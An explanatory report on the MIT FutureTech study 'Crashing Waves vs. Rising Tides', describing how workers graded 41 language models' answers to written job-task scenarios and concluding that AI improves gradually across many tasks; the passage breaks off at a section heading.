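# The MIT FutureTech "Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides" study of AI and job tasks

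## What the study asked and the ideas it uses

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce much of the writing that people do for pay, from lesson plans and staff rosters to project reports. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) measured how good that writing is, by the standards of people who do the work, and how fast it is improving. They did this to find out whether AI improves at work tasks suddenly, a few at a time, or gradually, across many at once.

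"Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides" finds that AI gradually gets better at many tasks at once. Newer models do better on both short and long tasks, across most kinds of work. The study finds little evidence that models go from failing at a narrow set of tasks to doing them reliably while remaining unable to do the rest.

The researchers call the sudden pattern a crashing wave and the gradual one a rising tide, and they treat the two as ends of a continuum. The difference matters mostly for how much warning people get. Under a crashing wave, a worker could see AI fail at nearly all of her tasks and then, a short time later, succeed at nearly all of them. Under a rising tide, she would see it do a passable job some of the time, then more of the time. A rising tide can still be fast, because "gradual" here describes how progress spreads over tasks, and the researchers say a fast one could be quite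 disruptive. They contrast their work with that of the research organisation METR, whose results on software and research tasks they read as a crashing wave, though METR does not use that label.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation now mostly ask which of a job's tasks a machine can do, rather than whether it can do the whole job, because a technology may transform one activity and leave the others unchanged. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, trace this approach to work on computerisation by the economist David Autor and colleagues. According to that work, computers replaced people in routine tasks and complemented them in non-routine ones, such as those that require judgement or dealing with other people.

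The standard list of job tasks in the United States is O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It has profiles of more than 900 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, each describing in about a line something that people in an occupation do. According to the Department of Labor, the information comes from ongoing surveys of workers, supplemented in some cases by occupation experts.

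O\*NET lists 27 tasks for waiters and waitresses, including taking orders, carrying plates, checking the age of people who want alcohol, rolling silverware and mopping floors. They also "prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes", one of the few tasks that consist mainly of words and numbers. An AI system that wrote flawless bills would still leave the waiter with 26 other tasks. So a success rate on tasks, however high, doesn't convert directly into a share of jobs.

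O\*NET also groups occupations with similar work, skills and training into job families. It has 23 of them, according to its *Browse by Job Family* help page. Mertens and colleagues report results for the 22 civilian families, such as Legal and Management.

O\*NET's task statements are so terse that "Train people in computer system use" could mean ten minutes beside a colleague's desk or a month of classes. The study therefore uses task instances, which are concrete scenarios written to represent an O\*NET task. In one, a restaurant's till system has just gone down, and someone must work out the bill for a party of five that wants three separate checks, with different tax rates on food and alcohol, a happy-hour discount and a gift card. This would take a person about five minutes. One of the longest examples, designing a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees,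 would take a week. The fuller version of the study covers about 12,000 instances.

### Estimating exposure and grading output

Until recently, most research that matched AI to tasks estimated exposure, meaning whether AI could help with a task, without giving the task to an AI. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern. For each O\*NET task, the researchers asked whether access to an LLM, or to software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Human annotators and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered from the task descriptions. The researchers concluded that around 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected.

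Much of that total depended on software that did not exist yet. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that people could do about 15% of tasks much faster with an LLM alone, and between 47% and 56% with tools built on top of LLMs. They said that their measure did not separate effects that help workers from effects that displace them, and they did not forecast timing.

Mouchel and colleagues note that economists were still using the scores in employment analysis in 2026, although newer models had replaced the ones the scores were about. When they rebuilt the index with seven newer models, they found that the count of exposed workers depended largely on how much credit a task gets for a speed-up that would need software nobody has built. No data can settle how much credit is right. In the version calibrated to observed AI use, the new index counted fewer exposed workers than the old one if such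 speed-ups got half credit, as Eloundou and colleagues gave them, but more if they got none.

The labels that models give tasks can also be unstable. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, asked models to label tasks from the description alone. Raising the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, changed more than 20% of the labels. When the models were also given descriptions of working conditions and relevant news and research to reason from, the figure dropped below 1.6%. Steadier labels aren't necessarily more accurate, but labels as unstable as the first set are a poor basis for policy.

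Another approach matches conversations with a chatbot to O\*NET tasks to see what people use AI for. This records real behaviour, but only on one company's platform. If few people use Claude for legal work, that may be because lawyers use a specialised product.

Mertens and colleagues instead had the models do the tasks and people with experience of the occupation grade the results. For the restaurant bill, one model's answer looked tidy and professional but charged two of the checks $6 each for half a plate of calamari that should have cost $3 after the discount. The worker who graded it noted factual errors. Another model split the bill correctly. An exposure label is assigned to the task, so it would be the same for both answers.

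The study grades model output, but it still relies on an exposure estimate to select its tasks. GPT-4 first judged which O\*NET tasks an LLM could speed up by more than 10%, and the researchers kept only those. This threshold is far lower than the 50% used by Eloundou and colleagues, so it includes a much wider range of work. Even so, every success rate in the study covers only tasks that a model had already judged at least somewhat suitable for an LLM, which are much narrower in scope than all human work.

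The grades do draw a line that exposure scores leave out, between helping a worker with a task and doing the task in her place. Graders used a scale from 1 to 9:

| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful: needs substantial to complete rework |
| 4–6 | Useful, but only after edits |
| 7 | Usable as it is, and minimally sufficient |
| 8 | Usable as it is, and of average quality |
| 9 | Usable as it is, and of superior quality |

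A draft with a grade of 5 may save someone an hour, but she still has to finish the job. A draft with a grade of 7 is one that, in the grader's opinion, a manager would accept without any edits. Since the authors' interest is automation, they count only grades of 7 or more as success. The success rate is the share of AI outputs that clear that bar. (Whether clearing it amounts to automating the task is a separate matter, and a contested one.)

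### The success–duration curve

For each instance, the grader also estimated how long the task would take a person. This estimate is the task duration, and it is separate from the time the AI takes, which is usually seconds. The success–duration curve plots the success rate against task duration. It generally slopes downward because models fail more often at longer tasks. The study distinguishes a wave from a tide by how steep this slope is.

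Suppose the curve is steep, so that a model completes nearly every one-hour task and almost no ten-hour task. A better model shifts the curve towards longer tasks. Tasks that were slightly too long for the old model go from mostly failed to mostly done, while success rates hardly change for very short tasks, which the old model could already do, and very long ones, which the new model still can't. If the curve is nearly flat, the same shift raises the success rate a little at every duration, and no group of tasks goes from mostly failed to mostly done.

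To put a number on steepness, the authors fit the curve on a scale of log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 60% success rate means odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, about 0.405. The scale is convenient because percentages run into a wall at 0 and at 100 and log-odds do not, so a straight line on this scale never predicts an impossible success rate. With *p* for the chance of success and *T* for task duration, the line is

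$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} T$$

where α sets the height of the curve and β is its slope: the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times as long.

In the fuller version of the study, the slope is −0.27, meaning that the log-odds of success fall by 0.27 when a task takes ten times as long. For example, if models succeed 60% of the time at a one-hour task, the log-odds fall from 0.405 to 0.135 for a ten-hour task. That lowers the success rate by six or seven percentage points, to between 53% and 54%. This very shallow slope is the study's main evidence for a rising tide.

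The same fall in log-odds changes the success rate less when the rate is near 0% or 100%. Starting from 95%, a drop of 0.27 lowers the rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. Likewise, a steady yearly gain in log-odds raises a middling success rate a lot but a very high one hardly at all, which is why progress over the last few percentage points before 100% is slow in the study's projections.

### Authors, funding and the two versions

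Matthias Mertens is the study's first author. His coauthors are Adam Kuzee, Brittany Harris, Harry Lyu, Wensu Li, Jonathan Rosenfeld, Meiri Anto, Martin Fleming and Neil Thompson. The team combines economics with computing and statistics, which suits MIT FutureTech, a group that studies trends in computing and AI and their effects on the economy. Thompson directs the group, which he founded in 2019 according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Neil Thompson* profile. Mertens and Fleming are also research scientists at that initiative, according to Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, the initiative's plain-language account of the findings.

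The paper's funding note lists Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and "a technology company", which the paper does not identify. Open Philanthropy has separately recommended a $3.6 million gift to MIT for Thompson's research on AI trends, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The company's name would be useful because the study grades 41 models, many of them commercial products, and readers cannot check whether the company sells one of them. Nothing in the results suggests bias, though, and the main finding concerns the shape of a curve across all the models rather than which company's model came first.

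Mertens and colleagues began collecting grades in September 2025 and published before they had finished. A first version appeared in April 2026, and a fuller one, dated 21 July 2026, keeps the words "Preliminary Findings" in its title.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| O\*NET tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Gradings of AI output | over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Slope (change in log-odds per tenfold task duration) | −0.31 | −0.27 |
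| Success rate, spring 2024 to summer 2025 | about 50% to about 65%, on tasks of 3–4 hours | about 60% to over 70%, on tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| Doubling time | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projected success on most text-based tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

With more than three times as many gradings, the slope was slightly flatter and the conclusion did not change. The doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the task duration that models can manage at a fixed success rate to double. Judged by this figure, progress appears to have sped up considerably between April and July, but the figure depends on the slope as well as on the pace of improvement. On a nearly flat curve, a tiny rise in the success rate greatly increases the duration models can manage, so a flatter slope shortens the doubling time even if the models improve no faster. For this reason the authors prefer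 to track the rise in success rates. The projections for 2029 and 2030 extrapolate past trends and refer only to minimally sufficient quality.

Both versions report results for models released between June 2023 and August 2025, so the newest model was almost a year old when the July version appeared. Later sections use the July figures unless otherwise noted.

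## How the workers' gradings were collected

Each grading in the study is one worker's opinion of one model's answer to one written scenario. AI models chose the tasks, wrote the scenarios and vetted them before any worker saw them, so the gradings depend a good deal on the researchers' instructions to those models.

### Choosing the tasks

Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen 18,786 task statements from O\*NET. GPT-4 sorted them into five bands by how much time an LLM would save a worker of average skill, from 10% or less to more than 75%. The researchers dropped the 7,018 tasks in the lowest band and kept the other 11,768 (62.6%).

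These estimates assumed a chatbot that only reads and writes text. GPT-4 also gave estimates for an LLM connected to other software and for one that handles images and sound, but the researchers did not use them to select tasks. This excluded tasks that AI could speed up only by querying a company database or looking at a photograph. However, the researchers broadened the selection by telling GPT-4 to count technology likely to reach the market within one or two years, as well as existing technology.

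Because the threshold is only 10%, a task can stay in the study even if most of it is manual. The researchers' example for the 10–25% band is running a scientific experiment, where an LLM can help document the protocol. Construction, cleaning and repair work can therefore appear in a study of written answers, because the models are given only the parts of those jobs that can be done in writing.

| Stage | O\*NET tasks left |
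|---|---|
| All task statements | 18,786 |
| GPT-4 expects time savings of more than 10% | 11,768 |
| GPT-5 produces enough valid scenarios | 11,536 |
| Graded by July 2026 | 6,648 |

The last drop, from 11,536 to 6,648, is due to unfinished collection. The researchers intend to cover the rest.

### Writing the scenarios

GPT-5 wrote six scenarios for every task that passed the screen, and these served as the study's task instances. Mertens and colleagues told it to describe a single situation in each, in at most 150 words, and to set the difficulty for an experienced worker. It also had to use plain language for manual trades and avoid anything that read like an exam question. A good answer had to fit on three pages.

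GPT-5 then checked its own scenarios against three requirements:

- **Text is enough.** The models can draft an email but can't send one, so a scenario that asked for the sending would fail.
- **Nothing is missing.** The scenario has to contain every fact that the answer needs, apart from general knowledge that a model would have or could look up.
- **The scenario covers a meaningful part of the O\*NET task.** GPT-5 estimated the share covered and marked down scenarios that only plan or describe work that someone would really have to carry out.

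The instructions for the coverage check include two examples. A home health aide helps clients bathe, eat and dress, and writing a procedure for helping them eat covers at most a tenth of that task. Drafting a user manual from a list of features covers nearly all of a technical writer's task.

GPT-5 rewrote the scenarios that failed, up to ten times per task. The researchers dropped 232 tasks for which it still could not produce enough valid scenarios. That left 11,536 tasks and 69,216 scenarios, six for each task. Graders would see only two of the six, and the other four were spares.

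The coverage check did not remove every scenario that replaces an activity with a plan for it. One example in the paper represents the task of helping students with coursework outside class. The scenario asks for an outline of a 30-minute video call with a student who has dyslexia and an essay due the next day. The outline must cover how to sort out the draft's problems, read a stanza together and correct a citation. The models write the outline but do not teach the student. A worker in the occupation still accepted the scenario as realistic and representative.

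GPT-5 is also one of the 41 models that answered the scenarios, so it may have had some advantage on those it wrote and vetted. That would matter most for a ranking of models, which isn't the study's purpose. More generally, a scenario written by an LLM may be tidier than the work it represents, with the constraints listed and the deliverables spelled out. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, points out that the models received all the information they needed, whereas at work it may be incomplete, hard to bring together or subject to regulation. Judging how closely such self-contained tasks resemble paid work requires comparison with other tests.

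### The models and their answers

The 41 models range from Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were among the best models of summer 2025. GPT-5 counts twice, with and without its extended "thinking" mode.

Mertens and colleagues chose models that varied in size, age and licence. They used five groups, Big, Medium, Small, Old and Wild Cards, the last for specialised or experimental models. They took four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and four proprietary ones from each group, plus a fifth proprietary model from Old. This variety lets them separate the effect of a model's size from that of its release date. However, an average over the whole pool is a poor measure of the best AI of the time, because it mixes GPT-5 with models that few companies would have used for serious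 work even then.

The researchers gave every model the same prompt, which contained the occupation, the task, the scenario, and an instruction to write a clear, well-organised answer of at most 700 words. They left all other settings at their defaults. They wanted differences in the grades to come from the models rather than the prompting, and they capped the length to reduce the graders' workload. The study therefore measures only first attempts. A real user can tell the model what she dislikes about a draft and ask for another, so the success rates may understate what a practised user would get.

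### Recruiting the graders

Collection began on 22 September 2025 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Graders had to live in the United States, have at least six months' work experience in the occupation they were grading, and have a Prolific approval rating of at least 75%. That rating is roughly the share of a person's past submissions that researchers accepted.

Six months is little experience to require for some of these occupations. A waiter has probably split hundreds of bills in that time, but a management trainee may never have designed a leadership programme. Graders picked a task from a list for their occupation and could choose one they knew, which partly offsets this problem.

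The grader then read a scenario and said whether she understood it and whether it was realistic and representative of the O\*NET task. If she answered no to any of these questions, she got a new scenario. Any scenario that a grader called unrealistic or unrepresentative was also removed for all graders and replaced with a spare. No task ran out of spares. These questions were the only chance for someone with experience of the job to reject GPT-5's description of what it involves. In a pilot that supplied 5.8% of the sample, the researchers did not ask about representativeness.

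After accepting a scenario, graders read and graded answers from five different models. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers. This guards against graders marking an answer up or down because of their opinion of AI. Some probably guessed anyway, since five people would be unlikely to write answers so neatly formatted and so similar in length.

One worker graded all five answers to a scenario, and the design did not require a second grader. This let the researchers cover thousands of tasks, but they can't tell from the gradings how often two experienced workers would agree about the same answer. If workers often disagree, the grades contain a lot of noise, which might flatten the success–duration curve and so affect the comparison with METR.

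### Grades and time estimates

Graders chose a grade on the 1–9 scale by considering how a hypothetical manager would view the answer. The top three grades, for answers that need no edits, give Mertens and colleagues three bars for success:

| Bar | Grades that count as success | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 7, 8 and 9 | Meets the minimum requirements of the task |
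| Average | 8 and 9 | At least comparable to the work of an average human worker |
| Superior | 9 only | Better than the work of an average human worker |

Six of the nine grades are for answers that need work, which leaves three for everything from barely acceptable to excellent. In the April data the average grade was 6.88 and the median was 7, the lowest acceptable grade, so a grader who was slightly too kind or too strict could easily turn a failure into a success or the reverse.

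Graders also reported how difficult the task was, how often it came up in their job, and how long it would take a person (the task duration). The durations are estimates, since nobody timed a person doing the work. In the April data, the median was 2.5 hours. A tenth were about 25 minutes or less, and a tenth were 30 hours or more. A few very long tasks pulled the average up to almost 12 hours.

In the main survey, graders gave this estimate after reading the five answers, which could affect the result. Reading a competent 500-word answer might make the task seem quicker than it otherwise would, and reading a weak one might make it seem harder.

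The researchers' check on this is hard to interpret. In the pilot, graders estimated the duration before seeing any answers, and leaving out those gradings barely changes the slope in the April data (−0.316, compared with −0.311). But these were only about 2% of the gradings, so removing them could not have changed the slope much. The same table gives a slope of −0.296 for estimates made beforehand, apparently for all 17,205 gradings, which doesn't fit the statement that only the pilot asked for the estimate first. If all graders did estimate first, the order made little difference.

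### A restaurant bill and a leadership programme

The restaurant bill from the previous section is a good test of the grading because it has a right answer. The time is 5:45 p.m., and the three checks are to cover:

- **Check A:** a burger at $14, pasta at $16, two cocktails at $11 each and half of a $12 plate of calamari.
- **Check B:** salmon at $22 and nachos that the manager has given away free, with a $15 gift card to apply.
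- **Check C:** a beer at $6 and the other half of the calamari.

Tax is 8% on food and 10% on alcohol, and appetisers are half price before 6 p.m.

At half price the calamari costs $6, so each half costs $3. The food on check A then comes to $33, or $35.64 with tax, and the cocktails come to $22, or $24.20 with tax. The total is $59.84. On check B the salmon costs $23.76 with tax, which leaves $8.76 after the gift card. Check C is $3.24 for the calamari plus $6.60 for the beer, or $9.84.

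Mertens and colleagues print one answer that gets all of this right and one that does not:

| | Correct answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Check A | $59.84 | $63.08 |
| Check B | $8.76 | $8.76 |
| Check C | $9.84 | $13.08 |
| Whole table | $78.44 | $84.92 |

The faulty answer lists "half calamari" on checks A and C and mentions the happy-hour discount, but it charges the two guests the full $12 between them. The rest of the arithmetic is correct, including the tax on the inflated amounts, so the party overpays by $6.48. To catch the mistake, a grader has to work out the price of half a plate of calamari. A grader who only checked that the taxes were separate and the sums added up would have accepted the bill.

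At the other end of the range is the week-long task of designing a manufacturer's leadership programme, called "Emerging Leaders" and meant for promising staff in junior positions. The firm loses 18% of its frontline supervisors a year. The programme has to work across three shifts, two sites and a unionised workforce, on a budget of $150,000, and participants can spend at most a tenth of their working time on it. It must include fair selection criteria, feedback from colleagues at all levels, coaching by executives, three job rotations or stretch assignments, and a final project for each participant. The scenario asks for five things in return:

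- a design for the cohort
- an outline of the curriculum
- a plan for involving managers
- a way to measure results
- a plan for dealing with risks.

The models had the same 700-word limit as for the restaurant bill, or about 140 words for each of the five items. A person who spent a week on the programme would presumably talk to the union and the shift managers, work through the budget line by line, and write much more than two pages, so the answer can only summarise such a plan.

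The meaning of a 7 is therefore unclear here. One grader might accept the answer as a good short outline. Another might compare it with the week's work she had in mind and mark it down for everything it leaves out. The first habit would make long tasks look easier for AI than they are, and the second would make them look harder. The restaurant bill doesn't have this problem, because 700 words is more than enough for three checks.

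A four-hour example in the paper falls between the two. A project manager must prepare 10 to 12 slides for a customer's steering committee and explain why one system shows the project as 65% complete and another as 58%. The models could write the text for the slides and the explanation, but not produce a finished presentation file.

### Exclusions and quality checks

Mertens and colleagues discarded more than a third of the data they collected. They also turned away 21% of the people who tried to take the survey, for lacking the required work experience. The researchers excluded the 9.8% of participants who failed more than one of the survey's four attention checks. They kept data only from graders who, after reading all five answers, agreed or strongly agreed that they'd had enough information and context to judge them. They also removed people who gave implausible time estimates, contradicted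 themselves, hurried through the pages or gave nearly the same grade to everything.

So many exclusions suggest that the researchers were careful, and also that the raw data were poor. Most of the rules are easy to defend, but the rule against repetitive grades is less clear-cut, because five answers to a simple task may all deserve an 8. Depending on the cutoff, an honest grader who gave five 8s could look like someone clicking without reading.

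Work experience is harder to check, since people who want the fee have a reason to claim experience they lack. The researchers could directly verify past employment for some participants in a subset of occupations. They found no meaningful difference between these participants' responses and those of people who had passed only the indirect checks, which offers some limited reassurance.

Graders may also have used AI. People on crowdwork platforms often use chatbots for writing tasks, and a grader with up to 3,500 words to read might ask one for a rating. The temptation is probably weaker here, because choosing a number from 1 to 9 takes much less effort than writing a paragraph. But checks for inattention and haste would mostly miss a grader who took their time and submitted a chatbot's rating.

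The researchers showed the five answers in a fixed order until 4 February 2026, then corrected this flaw by randomizing the order. A fixed order can bias the gradings because people tire or judge each answer against the one before. If small models always came last, for example, a grader's fatigue would look like a weakness of those models.

In the April data, 12,930 of the 17,205 gradings came from the fixed-order period. The slope was −0.340 for those and −0.223 for the gradings in random order. The researchers also estimated how much position had shifted the early grades and corrected them. The refitted curve had a slope of −0.305, close to the uncorrected −0.311. They conclude that the random-order gradings, if anything, strengthen the case for a flat curve.

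That seems fair, although the gap between −0.340 and −0.223 could be due to chance, given the margins of error. The two periods may also have covered different occupations. The problem should be much smaller in the July data, because fixed-order gradings make up only about a fifth of the total if the study added no more of them after April.

Correcting the order does not correct for who is missing from the sample. The preliminary sample leans towards somewhat lower-paid occupations, with a median wage of $29, compared with $33 across the 900 or more occupations the study aims to cover. It also has slightly too few occupations that require a postgraduate degree, and too little blue-collar work. The researchers think it plausible that occupations whose workers are hard to recruit are also harder to automate, which would mean the overall success rates are too high.

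Coverage of job families was very uneven in April. Computer and mathematical occupations had 1,955 gradings, while farming, fishing and forestry had 40. At five answers per scenario, those 40 gradings covered eight scenarios.

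## The rising-tide view: AI improves across most tasks at once

Mertens and colleagues base their case for a rising tide on two patterns in the gradings. AI does only slightly worse on long tasks than on short ones, and newer models beat older ones by about the same margin whatever the task's length. Together, these patterns make it unlikely that AI is about to master a narrow band of tasks while the rest stay out of reach. In its announcement of the April results, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), MIT FutureTech called crashing waves "the exception, not the rule".

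### The pooled curve

The authors put all 60,845 gradings together, across 41 models and 22 job families, and fitted one success–duration curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10} T$$

Here *p* is the chance that an answer is at least minimally sufficient, and *T* is the task duration in minutes. (It has to be minutes, although the paper's summary statistics are in hours. The median task takes 2.75 hours, or 165 minutes. Putting 165 into the formula gives a success rate of 60%, which is the average over all the gradings. Putting in 2.75 gives 71%.)

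| Task duration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% |
| 100 minutes | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 55% |

The success rate falls from 65% for half-hour tasks to 54% for 25-hour tasks, which are fifty times as long. A tenth of the gradings are for tasks of half an hour or less, and a tenth are for tasks of 25 hours or more. The decline is about a quarter as steep as the one "Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides" estimates from METR's data on software and research tasks.

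Duration is also a very poor predictor of whether a particular answer will pass. The curve scores about 0.005 on a scale where 0 means duration doesn't help predict success and 1 means it predicts success perfectly. These answers fail mostly for reasons other than the length of the task.

The slope stays shallow when the curve is fitted in other ways. Controlling for the graders' age, education, income and other characteristics gives a slope of −0.24, and also controlling for differences between the 41 models gives −0.25. Comparing tasks only within the same occupation flattens it to −0.17, so some of the small drop in the pooled curve comes from differences between occupations. Careless grading doesn't seem to explain the shallow slope either, since it was −0.267 among people who passed all four attention checks and −0.272 among those who failed one.

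The early gradings, which showed the five answers in a fixed order, weaken the support for the study's conclusion. In the July data their slope is −0.361, compared with −0.243 for the 48,205 gradings that used random order, so the better-designed part of the survey has the flatter curve. In the April data this gap could have been due to chance, but that is unlikely with the amount of data available in July.

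### Results at the three quality bars

Averaged over all models and durations, 60% of answers were minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least of average quality, and 27% were superior.

These figures imply that only about one answer in ten got exactly a 7. Most answers that met the lowest standard also met the next one, so the 60% isn't mainly borderline work. But 27% is a high share of superior work for a pool that includes several models small enough to run on a laptop, perhaps because much ordinary workplace writing is poor or because graders were generous to tidy prose.

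A higher bar for success greatly lowers the share of answers that meet it, but the curve stays flat. For models released before 2025, the slope is −0.28 at the minimally sufficient bar, −0.26 at the average bar and −0.22 at the superior bar.

The best models do somewhat better than the pool as a whole. Thompson and his colleague Damian Saccocio (2026) write in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that about two-thirds of these models' work is usable as it stands. They add that this average could mean that AI does some tasks well every time and others badly, or that it succeeds at any given task only some of the time. A firm has to find out which is true before it can decide what to check.

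### Results by job family

In the July data, AI's success rates across 22 job families range from 49.8% in Legal to 69.0% in Installation, Maintenance and Repair. If AI were mastering one kind of work after another, the rates should be very high in some families and very low in others. Krass describes performance as "surprisingly similar" across many of them.

The 69.0% at the top of that range is a success rate on a mechanic's paperwork and planning, which may be simpler than a lawyer's written work.

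The slopes are harder to compare. In about half the families, success clearly falls as tasks get longer. In the rest, the slope can't be distinguished from zero, but some of the samples are too small to show much, so this doesn't mean that half the economy has flat curves. The April figures for a few families illustrate the problem. The last column gives the 95% margin of error on the slope.

| Job family (April data) | Gradings | Success rate | Slope | Margin |
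|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Care and Service | 485 | 68.9% | −0.93 | ±0.53 |
| Management | 1,920 | 52.7% | −0.31 | ±0.20 |
| Computer and Mathematical | 1,955 | 55.9% | −0.25 | ±0.18 |
| Office and Administrative Support | 1,865 | 63.2% | −0.17 | ±0.20 |
| Legal | 250 | 46.8% | −0.04 | ±0.63 |
| Installation, Maintenance and Repair | 120 | 72.5% | −0.13 | ±1.14 |
| Farming, Fishing and Forestry | 40 | 62.5% | +0.72 | ±1.55 |

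The legal family's slope looks almost perfectly flat, but it could plausibly be anything from −0.67 to +0.59. The repair family's 120 gradings cover only 24 scenarios, and its margin of error is wide enough to include a slope as steep as METR's. Management, computing and office work are more informative because each had close to 2,000 gradings, and all three had shallow slopes with narrow margins.

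With more data, the gap between the highest and lowest success rates shrank from about 26 percentage points in April to 19 in July. This suggests that part of the earlier spread was noise, which supports the study's argument. Meanwhile, the number of families with a clearly negative slope rose from six to about half of the 22. More will probably join them as the survey continues, so it is safer to say that the slope is slightly negative in almost all families than that it is flat in half of them.

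"Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides" notes that Personal Care and Service was the exception in April. With a slope of −0.93, a success rate of 80% on a short task would fall to about 61% on a task ten times as long. The study's data may therefore contain a kind of work that looks more like a wave.

### Why longer tasks may be only slightly harder

Mertens and colleagues offer an explanation for why some curves are flatter than others. They picture a task as a chain of critical steps, in which one fatal mistake ruins the result. The number of critical steps, *N*, grows with the task duration:

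$$N = N_0\,T^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ sets how quickly the number of critical steps grows with task length. If γ is 1, a task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps. If γ is 0.25, it has only about 1.8 times as many.

A model gets through some number of steps, *B*, before its first fatal mistake, and it succeeds if *B* is at least as large as *N*. This number varies from one attempt to the next. The authors assume that its logarithm follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, with a spread of σ. From these assumptions they derive the log-odds line that they fit to the gradings, with the slope

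$$\beta = -\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}$$

A flat curve can therefore mean that longer tasks have few extra critical steps. The leadership programme, which would take a person a week to design, has many parts, but a weak plan for measuring results would not spoil the selection criteria. A flat curve can also mean that σ is large, so that how far a model gets before failing varies too much between attempts for the length of the task to matter much. The gradings determine only the ratio of γ to σ. "Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides" attributes the differences between job families to γ, which assumes that σ is the same in all of them.

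In this account, a better model can manage longer chains, but the tasks stay the same, so the curve should move up without changing its slope.

It's a neat derivation, but a single fatal mistake describes the restaurant bill better than it describes much of the other work.

In another scenario, the manager of a 150-room hotel needs a weekend roster that uses at most 760 staff hours, with shifts of no more than ten hours and at least 12 hours' rest between them. The grader found one model's answer confusing and noted missing steps. The answer included a claim that the roster met the limits but gave no total for the hours, which come to 402, well under the cap. A better answer included the staff names, every shift and a total of 514 hours.

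The weaker roster doesn't obviously fail at any critical step. Its main fault is that a manager would have to do more work before using it. Faults like this come in degrees, which is arguably a better reason to expect gradual progress than the chain of critical steps is.

### Larger models and newer models

"Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides" compares models by size and release date, because a flat curve at one point in time doesn't show how AI improves. It compares the 20 models with more than 100 billion parameters to the 21 smaller ones, and the 25 released in 2025 to the 16 released earlier. The table gives the differences in success rates, in percentage points, calculated from the study's fitted curves.

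| Task duration | Advantage of larger models | Advantage of newer models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| 100 minutes | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 minutes | 6.4 | 9.3 |

Larger models gain most on short tasks, so their curve is somewhat steeper than that of small models (a slope of −0.32, compared with −0.23). Newer models gain about equally at every duration, so their slope is almost identical to that of older models. The slight rise in the last column is well within the margin of error.

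The result for newer models is the stronger evidence for a rising tide, because workers experience progress as a series of releases. Newer models lead in log-odds by 0.36 at both the minimally sufficient and average quality bars, and by 0.41 at the superior bar. When old and new models are compared on the same tasks, performance improves by a similar amount in most job families.

Some of this advantage is due to size, since the newer group has a higher proportion of large models. Allowing for size reduces the newer models' lead on a 100-minute task by a little under a fifth. The correction is rough, because several companies don't publish the size of their models and the researchers had to classify their size by judgement.

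### How fast success rates rose

To measure the pace, the authors turn to frontier models, meaning the best ones available in each quarter, and add a release-date trend to the curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.438 + 0.411\,R - 0.308\,\log_{10} T$$

*R* is the model's release date in years since January 2023, and *T* is in minutes. Each additional year adds 0.411 to the log-odds of success, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. The slope is a little steeper than in the pooled curve, as expected for a group of mostly large models.

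This equation reproduces the study's headline result. The logarithm of 90 minutes is 1.954, and the middle of the second quarter of 2024 is 1.375 years after January 2023, so *R* is 1.375. The log-odds are then 0.438 + 0.565 − 0.602 = 0.401, which is a success rate of 60%. By the middle of the third quarter of 2025, *R* is 2.625, which raises the log-odds to 0.915 and the success rate to 71%.

The same calculation for shorter and longer tasks gives:

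| Task duration | 2024-Q2 | 2025-Q3 | Gain per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69% | 79% | 7.9 |
| 90 minutes | 60% | 71% | 9.2 |
| 24 hours | 51% | 63% | 10.0 |

The success rates in all three rows rise together, without a jump. The long tasks gain slightly more because they start near 50%, where a given change in log-odds moves the success rate most.

"Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides" also estimates how long AI's failure rate would take to halve at the pace seen between December 2024 and December 2025. For 90-minute tasks, the failure rate fell from about 34% to 26%, so it would halve in 2.4 years. Across task durations, the halving time ranges from 2.2 to 2.8 years. Short tasks are at the faster end because they lose a larger share of their remaining failures each year, even though their success rates rise by fewer percentage points.

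The equation assumes that the slope stays the same as models improve. "Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides" tests this by letting the slope change with the release date. The estimated change was 0.027 a year with a standard error of 0.031, too small to distinguish from zero. Separate curves for each quarter show a similar rise.

The 2024-Q2 group has only three models (GPT-4, Claude Opus 3 and Qwen 2 72B), while the 2025-Q3 group has ten. The later group includes cheaper models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so calling all of them frontier models is generous, although a stricter definition gives similar results. Inattentive grading may make progress look slower than it was. Across all 41 models, the release-date trend was 0.414 a year among graders who passed every attention check, compared with 0.336 among those who failed one.

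The 2.7-month doubling time comes from the same equation and is sensitive to the slope. The projections to 2030 extend the release-date trend beyond the models the workers graded.

### What workers would notice

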